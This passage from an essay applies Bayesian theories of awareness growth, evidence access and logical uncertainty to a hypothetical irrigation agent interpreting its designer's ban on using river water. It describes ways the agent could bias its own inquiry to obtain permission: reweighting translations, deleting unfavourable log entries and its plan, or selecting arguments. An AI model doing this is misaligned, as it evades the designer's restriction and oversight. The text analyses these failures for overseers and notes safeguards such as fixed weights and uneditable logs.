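| Weights on channel, 30-day, catchment | Chance of a breach now | If the water is fast (probability 0.6) | If the water is slow (probability 0.4) |
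|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

With a permission threshold of 0.6, this inquiry could lead to permission only under the weights in the last row, and it would do so 40% of the time. A successor that chose its own weights could therefore increase its chance of being allowed to pump while reproducing the old figure exactly. The designer can prevent this by fixing the weights before the successor knows what it could gain from them, but only for translations the designer has thought of.

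### A translation that nobody foresaw

Suppose the successor later reads the district's water law and finds the concept of licensed water, meaning water that nobody may take without a licence. The designer might have meant this by "the river". But the weights on the three existing translations already sum to 1, and conditionalization cannot assign weight to a new one because it only rescales credences that the agent already has.

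Economists and philosophers call it awareness growth when an agent comes to consider possibilities or distinctions that it could not represent before. They usually distinguish refinement, which splits an old possibility into finer ones, from expansion, which adds a possibility that the agent had left out.

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed the most widely discussed rule for these cases. They derive it from axioms about choice, including a new one under which a person's ranking of lotteries does not depend on which acts are under consideration. The rule covers discoveries of new acts, new consequences and new links between them. It requires the agent to keep the ratios between its old credences. If P is its credence before the discovery and P⁺ its credence afterwards, then for old possibilities A and B

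P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

If the successor gives the licensed-water translation a weight of 0.2, it must shrink the other three to 0.16, 0.24 and 0.40, which keeps them in the ratio 2 : 3 : 5. If nobody needs a licence to use the well, the chance of a breach is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

The ratios are intact, but the restriction has loosened. The rule does not fix how much weight the new translation should have. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, point out that it does not fully determine the revised probabilities, and they propose a further assumption to narrow them down. Without such an assumption, the successor could give licensed water a weight of 3/7. This would lower the chance of a breach to 0.4, which is enough for permission at a threshold of 0.6. Three new translations that allow pumping, with a weight of 1/7 each, would have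 the same effect.

The result also depends on which old claims the rule covers. Before the discovery, the agent had a credence of 0.7 in both the strict reading and "pumping is forbidden", because only the strict reading forbade it. If the agent preserves the ratio between "forbidden" and "not forbidden", its credence in "forbidden" will stay at 0.7 whatever new readings turn up, so it cannot learn anything from them. If it preserves the ratio between the strict reading and "forbidden", those two claims must remain equally probable, so any new reading that forbids pumping must have zero probability.

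In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew discusses a similar case from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You hear someone singing in the shower of a flat and think it equally likely to be the landlord or your friend Bob, who is a tenant. You then realise there may be another tenant. You previously gave "Bob" and "a tenant" equal credence, so if you keep them equal, you must give zero credence to the singer being the other tenant.

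Pettigrew's formal statement of the rule requires every claim in the agent's old set to also belong to its new set. The rule can therefore guide a successor that goes from three translations to four, but not the earlier step from "river" to the three translations, because "river water" does not appear in the new model until a translation defines it. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani's cases by separating two stages. The agent first revises the set of possibilities it considers, then extends its credences to the new set. Roussos argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second.

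### Steele and Stefánsson's objection

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson accept that reverse Bayesianism suits the restricted models its defenders use, but deny that rationality requires it in general. In each of their counterexamples, the agent becomes aware of a new possibility that bears on how its old ones compare. Suppose your partner tells you she will be working late, but you see her enter your best friend's house and conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely compared with a warm friendship, so you reasonably change the ratio between two of your old credences.

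Refinement can have the same effect. You are wondering whether the cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, and you realise for the first time that the film's language may be easy or difficult. You think the owner is simple-minded and so probably chose a film with easy language, which you associate with thrillers. A thriller then seems more likely than before.

A defender could reply that this example combines two events. First you become aware of language difficulty, which leaves the old ratios unchanged, and then learn something in the ordinary way. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives a similar formal rule, with reverse Bayesianism as the special case where the ordinary learning step is trivial. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) likewise generalise the 2013 result so that a discovery can rule out states the agent had thought possible. Steele and Stefánsson find the two-step account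 artificial because the second step would be a spontaneous change that is hard to explain.

For someone checking an AI agent, though, the separation would be useful even if it is artificial. If the successor must keep its old ratios when it adopts a new concept, and can change them only by citing evidence, the designer can inspect that evidence. Steele and Stefánsson argue that a growth in awareness can affect every old claim, since each claim now relates to a larger set of possibilities, and so there is no general way to pick out the credences that should stay fixed. On their view, the successor could say that thinking about licensed water had changed how it understood the other translations, and the designer would have no general test for whether the change was reasonable.

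Pettigrew's counterexample shows how much an agent might gain from this freedom. Someone with no relevant information about a friend's politics gives equal credence to the friend being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. They then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, and spread their credence equally over the four positions, because they would have done so had they known of all four at the start. Their credence that the friend is a liberal rises from 1/3 to 1/2, which Pettigrew considers reasonable. But an irrigation agent that spread its credence equally over the readings it knew of could divide the lax reading into "allowed in a drought", "allowed at night" and "allowed for seedlings". Its credence that the designer intended some form of permission would then rise from 1/2 to 3/4. Reverse Bayesianism would rule out this increase, but it would also rule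 out the one Pettigrew considers reasonable.

Pettigrew then considers six arguments that philosophers give for Conditionalization. All six support it when an agent gains evidence, but when the agent's awareness grows, they support three different norms. One places no constraint on the new credences, one ties them loosely to the old, and one is implausibly strict. He concludes that rationality constrains our response to new possibilities much less than our response to new evidence.

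Schipper (2025) shows in a preliminary note that an agent with slightly less than full confidence in its own prior may not appear to follow reverse Bayesianism. The agent has several priors and a degree of confidence in each. When it becomes aware of something new, it updates all of them by reverse Bayesianism and adopts the one it now has most confidence in, which may not be the one it used before. The change can look arbitrary to an observer who sees only the adopted prior.

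It also matters who introduces a new concept. The farm manager, who wants to use the well, might be the one who tells the successor about licensed water. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, note that disclosure can provide information as well as expand awareness, and their agents can reason about what others are aware of. The successor should therefore ask why the manager raised this translation and not one that forbids the well. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) considers a related worry about reverse Bayesianism, that someone may strategically expand the possibilities another person is aware of. Its model applies reverse Bayesianism only to the types of opponent that the newly aware person cannot rule out.

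### Whether a Reflection principle survives

The rules above concern how an agent should respond once its awareness has grown. An agent that merely expects its awareness to grow faces a different question. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, defend a principle for this case that they call Awareness Reflection. It extends van Fraassen's Reflection to an agent that predicts that it will gain awareness and that nothing else relevant to its beliefs will happen. For any claim A that the agent already considers, and any more aware credences P⁺ that it might come to have:

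P(A | P⁺) = P⁺(A)

Like the original principle, the averaged version follows if the agent can list the credences it might end up with. The averaged version is conservation of expected evidence for an agent that expects to acquire new concepts.

They support the principle with a Dutch book argument, which shows that an agent with certain credences would accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Suppose the irrigation agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its successor's credence in the strict reading will be 0.3. Even on the supposition that this happens, its own credence in the strict reading is 0.7. It will accept these bets as fair:

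- It pays 0.35 for a bet that returns 1 if the strict reading is correct and the successor's credence is 0.3.
- It pays 0.35 for a bet that returns 0.7 if the successor's credence is something else.
- It pays 0.2 for a bet that returns 0.4 if the successor's credence is 0.3.

The agent has paid 0.9 in total. If the successor's credence is not 0.3, the agent gets back 0.7 and loses 0.2. If the credence is 0.3, the agent gets back 0.4, and the bookmaker then pays the successor 0.3 to accept a bet that costs the successor 1 if the strict reading is correct. This new bet cancels the outstanding one, so the loss is again 0.2.

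Awareness Reflection is weaker than reverse Bayesianism. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, you give a credence of 0.4 to sun, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to some kind of weather you have not thought of. You expect that once you think of it, your credences in sun and cloud are equally likely to be 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6. Your expected credence in each is still 0.4, so you satisfy Awareness Reflection, even though you are certain that the ratio of your credence in sun to your credence in cloud will change.

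So a Reflection principle does survive, and an irrigation agent that satisfies it cannot expect new concepts to raise its credence in the lax reading on average. But the principle applies only if the agent can specify the credences it might end up with, which is hard when it does not know what concepts are coming. The principle also covers only claims that the agent already considers, so it assumes that the successor can still assess the lax reading. A translation would make that possible.

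The principle also makes an exception for what Steele and Stefánsson call epistemic interference, such as taking a mind-altering drug. They do not think anyone can recognise interference from the size or direction of the change in credence. An agent that foresaw its successor adopting the channel translation could therefore class this as interference and coherently keep its own credence at 0.7, but the restriction would still loosen. Such exceptions trouble Bayesians more widely because, as Briggs explains in *Distorted Reflection*, the same style of Dutch book argument supports both Reflection and Conditionalization, so if it fails for one, it may be unreliable for the other.

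If the agent instead trusts its successor, it can satisfy the principle by revising its own estimate. Suppose the agent is sure its successor will put the chance of a breach at 0.1, and regards the successor as the same reasoner with better concepts. It should then lower its own estimate from 0.7 to 0.1 today. The principle requires only that the two estimates agree, and the successor's takes precedence because the successor is more aware.

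Steele and Stefánsson extend the idea to preferences. An agent that wants to leave the well alone, but predicts that greater awareness will make it want to pump, would pay now to have the pump locked. They suggest this is irrational if its later self would differ only in being more aware, because the agent would be paying to act on less information. The agent's designer could reasonably want the lock, because the designer may trust the old concept more than whatever replaces it.

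### Keeping some weight in reserve

An agent that suspects its list of translations is incomplete can give some weight to "a translation not yet on the list", which philosophers call a catch-all. Suppose the successor sets aside 0.1 for it and scales the other three weights down to 0.18, 0.27 and 0.45. Those three contribute 0.63 to the chance of a breach. If the successor assumes that an unknown translation would forbid the well with probability 0.7, the total is 0.70 again.

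When the licensed-water translation is introduced, it takes its weight from the reserve. If the translation allows use of the well, the chance of a breach falls from 0.70 to 0.63. Without a reserve, the successor could have chosen a weight large enough to lower that chance to 0.40. The catch-all makes the new translation part of a claim that the agent held all along, so the theorem applies to it. The size of the reserve limits how far a new idea can loosen the restriction before there is any evidence.

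The difficulty is choosing the two numbers, 0.1 and 0.7. The standard complaint is that an agent has no principled way to assign a probability to possibilities it knows nothing about. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson quotes several philosophers who make this complaint and replies that ordinary Bayesianism can accommodate catch-alls, and that awareness growth consists in telling apart possibilities that the agent previously lumped together. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of "everything else" without access to the full set of possibilities, and prefer to define the agent's possibilities relative to what it is aware of. In a direct response, *On Algebra Relativisation* (2024), de Canson argues that defining them this way produces insurmountable difficulties.

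An agent may have some evidence about how often new possibilities turn up. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) models a person who samples objects one at a time and has beliefs about whether the next will be of a kind new to them. If two of the farm's last twenty changes of model had produced a translation that nobody had listed, 0.1 would be a sensible reserve. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson also allow that an agent can use its experience of earlier unforeseen possibilities to judge whether new ones are likely to be good or bad. The successor could check how often earlier surprises turned out to forbid something, although twenty cases would be little evidence.

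The reserve can also be too small. The successor might realise that the designer's letters, which it read long ago, make much more sense if "the river" meant licensed water. If the letters are ten times as likely under that translation as under the others, that translation's weight should rise from 0.1 to about 0.53, and the chance of a breach should fall to about 0.33. This update is legitimate, but the successor estimated the factor of ten after it had both the letters and the new translation. The theorem ensures that its credences balance only if it would have given the same likelihoods before reading the letters, when it could not have stated them.

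### What would count as evidence for a translation

Evidence that supports the successor's new model need not support any particular translation. The successor learns from the dye test how water moves between the well and the channel. A positive result would raise the overall chance of a breach from 0.70 to about 0.79, and a negative result would lower it to about 0.59. The weights on the translations would stay at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 either way, because all three describe the same water. Learning to predict the flow, however accurately, would not show the successor which part of it the designer had called the river.

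An observation is evidence for a translation only if it is more likely when the designer meant that translation than when the designer meant something else. The former assistant's answer qualifies. So would a letter saying that the channel must not run dry in August, because a designer who meant the 30-day translation is more likely to have written it than one who cared only about water already in the channel. Past decisions would also help. If the designer once stopped a neighbour from digging a ditch far from the bank, the channel translation becomes less likely.

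Such evidence may not be enough to settle the question. The designer may never have thought about groundwater, let alone how many days it takes to reach the channel. Someone could then ask what the designer would have said about the well if the successor had explained the flow model, but the answer may depend on the explanation. The designer might have forbidden the well after first seeing a map of the catchment, but allowed it after first seeing the wilting crop. A claim about what the designer would have said is definite only if someone specifies the explanation in advance, much as Armstrong and colleagues had to specify what counts as asking.

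If no fact about the designer favours one translation over another, the weights are a policy for applying an old word to a new model, not credences that evidence could confirm. The successor can still follow that policy and leave the well alone at 0.7 without settling on one translation. But changing the weights to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would not be a mistake about any fact, and conservation of expected evidence gives no grounds for objecting to it. Whether the successor would want to make that change depends on whose values it uses to judge the result.

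## Agents that do not update ideally

So far, the irrigation agent has responded correctly to whatever it learned. Suppose the lax reading is again a fixed claim about what the designer meant, and the agent gives it a credence of 0.3. That credence can still drift upwards if the agent cannot tell what evidence it has, forgets some of it, uses an unusual kind of probability, or has not finished thinking. In some of these cases the agent could predict the drift, and could therefore also arrange for it to happen.

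### Evidence the agent cannot identify

Salow states the access principle, the assumption that an agent can identify its evidence, in two halves. If a proposition is part of the agent's evidence, the evidence must entail that the proposition is part of it. If a proposition is not part of the evidence, the evidence must entail that it is not.

Many philosophers think the second half fails. On their view, someone who looks at a red wall in good light gets conclusive evidence that the wall is red, while someone who looks at a white wall under a red lamp gets evidence only that it looks red. The two walls look the same, so the second person cannot tell that they lack the first person's evidence.

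Salow shows how someone could exploit this. For the irrigation agent, suppose a helper who knows what the designer meant prepares a white wall. The helper paints it red if the lax reading is correct and shines a red lamp on it if the strict reading is correct. The agent knows about the arrangement and points its camera at the wall. If the lax reading is correct, the agent's evidence includes the fact that the wall is red, so its credence rises to 1. If the strict reading is correct, the agent learns only that the wall looks red, which it expected in either case, and its credence stays at 0.3. Its expected credence is

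0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51

The agent could work this out before looking, so it would foresee a possible rise with no risk of a fall.

A second scheme uses a clock with a single hand and no markings. The agent can tell where the hand points only to within a minute, so if the hand is at 52, the agent learns only that it is somewhere from 51 to 53. The helper sets the hand to 53 if the lax reading is correct, and otherwise tosses a coin to choose between 52 and 54. The agent learns nothing new if the lax reading is correct. If the strict reading is correct, it can rule out one of the two strict settings, which raises its credence in the lax reading to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35), or about 0.46. A second clock with a fresh coin toss would raise it to 0.63, enough to pass a permission threshold of 0.6. So the clocks lead to permission only when the designer meant to forbid the well. If the agent also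 used the wall, it would be sure to get permission whatever the designer meant.

Someone who rejects the access principle could say that the agent would not become more confident, because it could not tell that its evidence had improved. Salow answers by combining the wall with a clock. The wall provides favourable evidence if the claim is true, and the clock provides it if the claim is false, so the agent knows afterwards that its evidence has improved, even if it can't say how. It would then be odd for the agent not to become more confident.

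Salow thinks such a scheme obviously could not work. He proves that, under the idealisations listed earlier, an inquiry can be biased only if access fails. He also argues that anyone could turn a failure of access into a biased inquiry, because every failure contains the structure of either the wall or the clock. Since he finds biased inquiry absurd, he concludes that the access principle is true.

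This conclusion is easy to accept for an agent whose evidence is its camera image. The image is the same whether the helper used paint or a lamp, so the agent's credence stays at 0.3 in both cases. But Salow admits that the principle has a drawback. A rational person can apparently be wrong about almost anything, including whether a wall is red. If only truths count as evidence, someone who wrongly believes that the wall is red does not have its redness as evidence, and the principle implies that they should be able to tell that they lack it.

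Salow suspects, in a footnote, that a weaker claim would be enough. His *Elusive Externalism* develops the idea that access can fail, but that rational agents can never suspect it fails for them. On that view, the irrigation agent's credence might drift because of evidence it could not identify, but the agent could not expect this or plan an inquiry around it.

### Predictable shifts that may be rational

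Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, starts from similar cases and draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks people can often predict how their opinions will move, for example after choosing a university where most people hold a particular view. He argues that such predictable shifts can be rational when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is rational to be unsure how confident it should make you.

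Dorst distinguishes rational shifts from motivated reasoning by requiring an agent to value its later credences. An agent values them if, for any decision it might face, it expects them to lead to a choice at least as good as the one it would make now. He proves that without ambiguity, this requirement is equivalent to the averaged form of Reflection. With ambiguity, an agent can value its later credences even though it expects them to be higher on average than its current ones.

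The wall passes this test because the agent's credence in the lax reading becomes more accurate if that reading is correct and stays the same if that reading is wrong. The clock fails because its only effect on this credence is to raise it when the lax reading is wrong.

Dorst also gives a less artificial example. A fair coin decides whether someone sees a string of letters and blanks that can be completed into an English word, such as P_A_ET (planet), or one that cannot. Someone who finds a word can be certain that the string is completable, but someone who finds nothing may wonder whether they missed an obvious word, and may be responding to subtle hints that they cannot identify.

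| What happens | Probability | Credence if only finding a word counts | Credence in Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and the person finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| There is a word but the person misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.58 |

In Dorst's model, someone who misses a word still picks up some of the hints, so their credence that there is a word should be 2/3. But they cannot be sure that 2/3 is the right response because, for all they know, there is no word and their credence should be 1/3. This update is never less accurate than the standard one and sometimes more accurate, but it raises the average credence from 0.5 to about 0.58.

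*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a person can assign a prior probability to each combination of whether there is a word and whether they find one. The evidence would then no longer be ambiguous, and the predictable shift would disappear. But Dorst's standard model already uses those probabilities, and the person's posterior probabilities in it average 0.5. His other model adds hints that affect what the person should believe even though the person can't identify them. The objection works only if a rational person can always identify their evidence, and Salow and Dorst disagree about whether that is true.

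Dorst tested the effect on 250 English speakers, and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Each participant received evidence about four coin tosses. Some saw word searches, and half of them were told that a completable string meant heads, while the other half were told that it meant tails. The rest saw a marble drawn from an urn. For half of the urn group, the urn held one black marble and one of another colour if the coin had landed heads, and no black marbles if it had landed tails. The other half had the opposite arrangement. A black marble showed how the coin had landed and any other colour was weak evidence, but neither was ambiguous. The urn condition therefore tested whether people would shift in the same way just from responding too little to weak evidence.

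| Evidence | Mean final confidence in heads when conclusive evidence could only favour heads | When it could only favour tails | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word searches | 57.7% | 36.3% | 21.4 points |
| Urn draws | 54.6% | 48.1% | 6.5 points |

The two word-search groups diverged, and by significantly more than the urn groups. But a preregistered test did not support the proposed mechanism. If people respond to hints of a word they have missed, those who reported finding nothing should have been more confident that the string was completable when it actually was. Their average confidence was 42.0% when it was completable and 39.0% when it was not, which was not a significant difference. Dorst did find a significant difference in an unplanned analysis that counted people as having found a word only if they reported 100% confidence.

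The overall average of 57.7% is close to the model's 58%, but the separate averages for completable and uncompletable strings are not. Participants for whom a completable string meant heads averaged 67% confidence when the string was completable and 48% when it was not, whereas the model gives 83% and 33%. Participants barely lowered their confidence after an unsuccessful search, which could also mean they gave too little weight to finding nothing. The experiment shows that Dorst could predict the shift but, as he acknowledges, not that the participants could have predicted it themselves.

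The irrigation agent's equivalent of a word search would be searching its memory for a remark in which the designer allowed something like the well. If Dorst is right, the agent could foresee that such searches would raise its average credence in the lax reading and still be rational to carry them out.

That would not necessarily give the agent more permissions. Dorst notes that if an agent values its later credences and assigns probability *s* to their reaching some level *t*, its present credence must be at least *s* × *t*. An agent that starts at 0.3 therefore has at most a 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 chance of passing a threshold of 0.6, the same ceiling as before. The wall raises the expected credence to 0.51, but the agent gets permission only 30% of the time, and never wrongly.

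### Planned forgetting

An agent that can arrange to forget things can exceed that ceiling. Suppose the irrigation agent can delete entries from its log and remembers only what the log contains. It questions up to three pump operators, each right 80% of the time with independent errors. It deletes every "strict" answer, stops at the first "lax" one, and then deletes the record of its plan. If it finds a single "lax" answer in the log the next morning, it will treat that answer as the only one it ever received, and its credence will rise to 0.63.

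The agent is now doing to its later self what the farm manager did when he passed on only a favourable answer. It has a 64% chance of getting permission, including a 34% chance of getting it when it should not. On the evening it makes the plan, it can calculate that its credence the next day will average about 0.51, but by then it will not know that anything went wrong.

The plan works only if the later agent is naive about the filtering. If the agent knew that it always filtered its answers, a lone "lax" entry would raise its credence only to 0.47. Even if it assigned only a 13% probability to having filtered them, the entry would leave its credence slightly below 0.6. So an agent with a realistic view of its own habits gains little unless it can forget them. The designer could prevent the scheme by keeping a log that the agent cannot edit.

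Salow's result assumes that the agent loses no information, but he thinks that people rely on forgetting. He suggests that hinting for compliments would be pointless if we were not so good at forgetting how hard we had tried to get them.

Forgetting can also cause drift when the agent does not select what it forgets. Dorst imagines someone who does a long series of word searches, each linked to a separate coin toss. After each one, she forgets the letters but keeps her level of confidence about the toss. He points out that anyone who might forget anything fails his original test, because they should prefer their present opinion on some question. He therefore relaxes the test to cover only the questions the person should care about, which in this case are how the searches went and how the coins landed.

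With each search, she expects to become more accurate about those questions. But over the whole series, her average credence in heads rises to about 0.58. Since the tosses are independent, she becomes almost certain that more than half the coins landed heads, although she began with a credence of about 0.5 in that claim. If the series is long enough, she could have predicted this from the start with arbitrarily high confidence.

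At the start, she would not want to do the whole series, because she expects it to make her less accurate about whether most coins landed heads. But she wants to do the first search, and once she has done it and forgotten the letters, she wants to do the next. An irrigation agent could drift in the same way while reviewing hundreds of the designer's past decisions, if it were better at recognising reasons to allow something than reasons to forbid it. It could do this without hiding any evidence from itself, and each step would pass Dorst's relaxed test.

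### Probabilities that are only finitely additive

The proof of the theorem adds up the probabilities of separate results. If infinitely many results are possible, this requires countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities occurs is the sum of their individual probabilities. Some probability theorists accept only finite additivity, the same rule for finite lists. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld's *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996) shows that a Bayesian whose probabilities are only finitely additive may be able to design an experiment that is certain to raise the probability of a chosen hypothesis.

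Suppose a sealed file contains the designer's notes and a whole number. The agent believes that if the lax reading is correct, the number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. If the strict reading is correct, it considers every whole number equally likely. Countable additivity rules out the second belief because infinitely many equal probabilities add up to zero or infinity rather than 1. Finite additivity allows each number to have probability zero even though the agent is certain that one of them is in the file.

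If the agent opens the file and finds the number *n*, its credence in the lax reading becomes

P(L | n) = 0.3 × (1/2)ⁿ / (0.3 × (1/2)ⁿ + 0.7 × 0) = 1

This happens whatever the number is, so the agent is certain that opening the file will make it certain of the lax reading, even though its credence in that reading today is 0.3. The probabilities of the individual numbers add up to only 0.3. The remaining 0.7 does not belong to any particular number, so the sum in the proof does not include it.

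This failure is the easiest in this section to foresee, because the agent knows exactly what its final credence will be. An agent that wanted an accurate view of the designer's meaning might even give up resources to keep the file closed, although opening it requires none, while an agent that wanted permission would open it.

The problem disappears if the agent thinks the number cannot exceed a million. A number of 19 or less would then raise its credence in the lax reading, while a number of 20 or more would lower it. If the strict reading is correct, the number is almost certain to be 20 or more, and the expected credence is 0.3 again. A computer with limited memory can distinguish only finitely many results, so this failure matters mainly for idealised agents. Salow leaves open whether such cases count against his principle or against the mathematical models that produce them.

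### Arguments the agent has not worked through

Every real agent has limited time to think. The irrigation agent may have the designer's letters and the district's water law in memory without having worked out what they imply about the well. It can then change its credence by thinking, without new evidence, and it can choose which arguments to consider.

Suppose an agent has yet to work through a long argument about the legal definition of a river. Its credence in the lax reading is 0.3. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the argument will support that reading, and it expects its credence to rise to 0.7 if the argument does and fall to 0.2 if it doesn't. Its expected future credence is therefore 0.45, which is inconsistent with its current 0.3. An ideal Bayesian would never hold these four figures together, but an agent with limited time might hold them for months without combining them.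 Once it calculated the average, it could foresee the drift and should revise at least one figure. Until then, it could keep choosing arguments of this kind and become more confident in the lax reading each time.

Choosing which arguments to consider would not help an agent that had already allowed for how strong it expected them to be, just as choosing the creationist book does not help a well-informed reader. Salow thinks biasing one's own thinking is therefore harder than it might seem, but his formal proof does not cover this case, because thinking may produce no new evidence.

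*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm for an agent in this position. The algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises those probabilities as it computes. The statements can include claims about the results of long calculations and about the algorithm's own probabilities.

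"Logical Induction" treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the statement is true. Its main requirement is roughly that no trading strategy a computer can run in a reasonable time can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. If the agent's prices kept rising predictably from 0.3 to 0.45, a trader could repeatedly buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one. An agent that meets the requirement must eventually stop making this mistake.

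One consequence is a version of conservation of expected evidence for unfinished computation. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which presents the same theory, calls it "No Expected Net Update". Let Pₙ be the agent's probability on day *n*, Eₙ its expectation that day, and f(n) some later day. For a suitable sequence of statements φₙ, the theorem states that

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)] → 0 as n → ∞

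The difference between the agent's current probability and the probability it expects to have later shrinks towards zero. The agent also learns to trust its later probabilities more than its current ones, because it will have had longer to think.

The theorem does not limit how large the difference can be on any particular day. The requirement rules out only unlimited profits, so a trader may still make a profit of 0.15 once, or even several times. If the irrigation agent needs an answer about the well this summer, a long-run guarantee does not stop it from expecting its credence to rise from 0.3 to 0.45 by August.

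The guarantee also assumes that a separate process eventually proves every theorem. It wouldn't cover an agent that always skipped arguments for the strict reading. It also wouldn't cover an agent that is uncertain what the designer meant by "river", unless someone can express that question in the formal language. A trained language model has no such guarantee, even in the long run.

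## Whether the designer can rely on what the agent expects

Even if the irrigation agent updates perfectly, it calculates its expected credence from its own probabilities, which may differ from the designer's. Suppose the designer wrote the instruction years ago and can't remember whether they considered the well, but doubts they meant to allow it. The designer gives the lax reading a credence of 0.05, while the agent gives it 0.3.

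### The 80% test with the designer's weights

Both agree that the former assistant answers correctly 80% of the time. The agent expects to hear "lax" with probability 0.38, but the designer puts that probability at 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23. The agent will still update from its own starting point, to about 0.63 after "lax" and about 0.10 after "strict". The designer's forecast of the agent's credence is therefore

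0.23 × 0.63 + 0.77 × 0.10 ≈ 0.22

So the agent expects its credence to stay at 0.30 on average, and the designer expects it to fall to 0.22.

This is only partly reassuring if the agent has a permission threshold of 0.6. The designer thinks permission is less likely than the agent does (0.23 against 0.38) but thinks wrongful permission is more likely (0.19 against 0.14). The designer therefore expects 83% of permissions to be mistakes. The gap is wider for the search that stops after five of the seven boxes. The designer expects that search to lower the agent's credence to 0.19 on average, but also thinks it has a 27% chance of leading to wrongful permission.

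### Credence in the truth is expected to rise

The designer expects the agent's credence in the lax reading to fall because the test tends to move the agent towards the truth. After the answer, that credence will average 0.52 if the lax reading is correct and 0.20 if the strict reading is correct. The agent gives the lax and strict readings probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, so it expects an average of 0.30. The designer gives them probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, and so expects 0.22.

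*The principle of predicted improvement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the general result to answer a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about why anyone should collect new data if they expect to be no more confident in any hypothesis after seeing it. The post's answer is that they should expect to become more confident in the true hypothesis, even though they don't know which one it is. The irrigation agent's expected credence in the correct reading is now 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. After one question to the assistant, it will be about 0.71.

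For a single claim, the proof takes one line. If L is true, the expected later credence in L is

Σ P(Eᵢ | L) × P(L | Eᵢ) = Σ P(Eᵢ) × P(L | Eᵢ)² / P(L) ≥ P(L)

The first step uses Bayes' rule. The second holds because the average of a quantity's square is never less than the square of the quantity's average, which here is P(L)². The two sides are equal only if the evidence has no bearing on the claim.

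The economists Francetich and Kreps show in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray...on Average* (2014) that the logarithm of the credence in the true state is also expected not to fall. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) proves a stronger result about the whole distribution of later credences. It implies that the agent is at least as likely to pass any threshold when the lax reading is correct as it is overall, and therefore no more likely than overall when the strict reading is correct. The assistant's chance of passing is 0.8 if the lax reading is correct, 0.38 overall and 0.2 if the strict reading is correct.

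### Information validates the prior

If the agent's credence in the lax reading is *p* and the designer's is *q*, the designer's forecast of the agent's later credence can be written as

p + k × (q − p)

Here *k* is the agent's average later credence if the lax reading is correct, minus its average later credence if that reading is incorrect. For the assistant's answer, *k* = 0.52 − 0.20 = 0.32. Because *k* ranges from 0 for useless evidence to 1 for conclusive evidence, the designer expects the agent's credence to move towards the designer's own but not past it.

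Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, extend this to quantities with any finite number of possible values. They consider two Bayesians, Anne and Bob, who know each other's priors and disagree. Under certain ordering conditions, Anne expects a more informative experiment to bring Bob's average estimate closer to her prior estimate. One experiment counts as more informative than another if adding random noise to its results could reproduce the other's. Bob, for his part, expects the evidence to bring Anne closer to him:

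| How often the assistant is right | Agent's later credence, as the designer expects it | Designer's later credence, as the agent expects it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 95% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The agent and the designer also both expect to disagree less after better evidence, although a particular answer can increase their disagreement. If the assistant says "lax", the agent's probability rises to 0.63 and the designer's only to 0.17, so the gap grows from 0.25 to 0.46.

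Kartik and colleagues use the theorem to study a sender who spends resources to make a receiver too optimistic. The sender gains less from this when the receiver will later see good independent evidence. The same reasoning applies to self-serving belief change. Suppose a drought leads the agent to raise its credence in the lax reading from 0.3 to 0.5 without evidence. An onlooker who still gives that reading 0.3 expects one answer from the assistant to lower the agent's credence to 0.43 on average. If the assistant were right 95% of the time, the onlooker would expect it to fall to 0.34.

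The ordering conditions always hold when there are only two possible values. With more, the first condition is that Bob's probability divided by Anne's either never falls or never rises as the value increases. The second is that higher results favour higher values. *Online Appendix to Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) gives an example with three possible values in which the experiment breaks the second condition and Bob's estimate moves away from Anne's.

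On the farm, the instruction might allow the agent to take 0, 5,000 or 10,000 litres a day from the well. The designer gives these readings probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The agent gives them 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49, so it estimates its allowance at 7,350 litres. An old record will show only whether 5,000 litres is the correct figure. The designer is 99% sure that it isn't, and if the record rules it out, the agent will raise its estimate to about 9,600 litres. The designer should therefore expect this accurate record to make the agent more permissive, even though the designer's own estimate is 150 litres.

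### When the agent takes silence for permission

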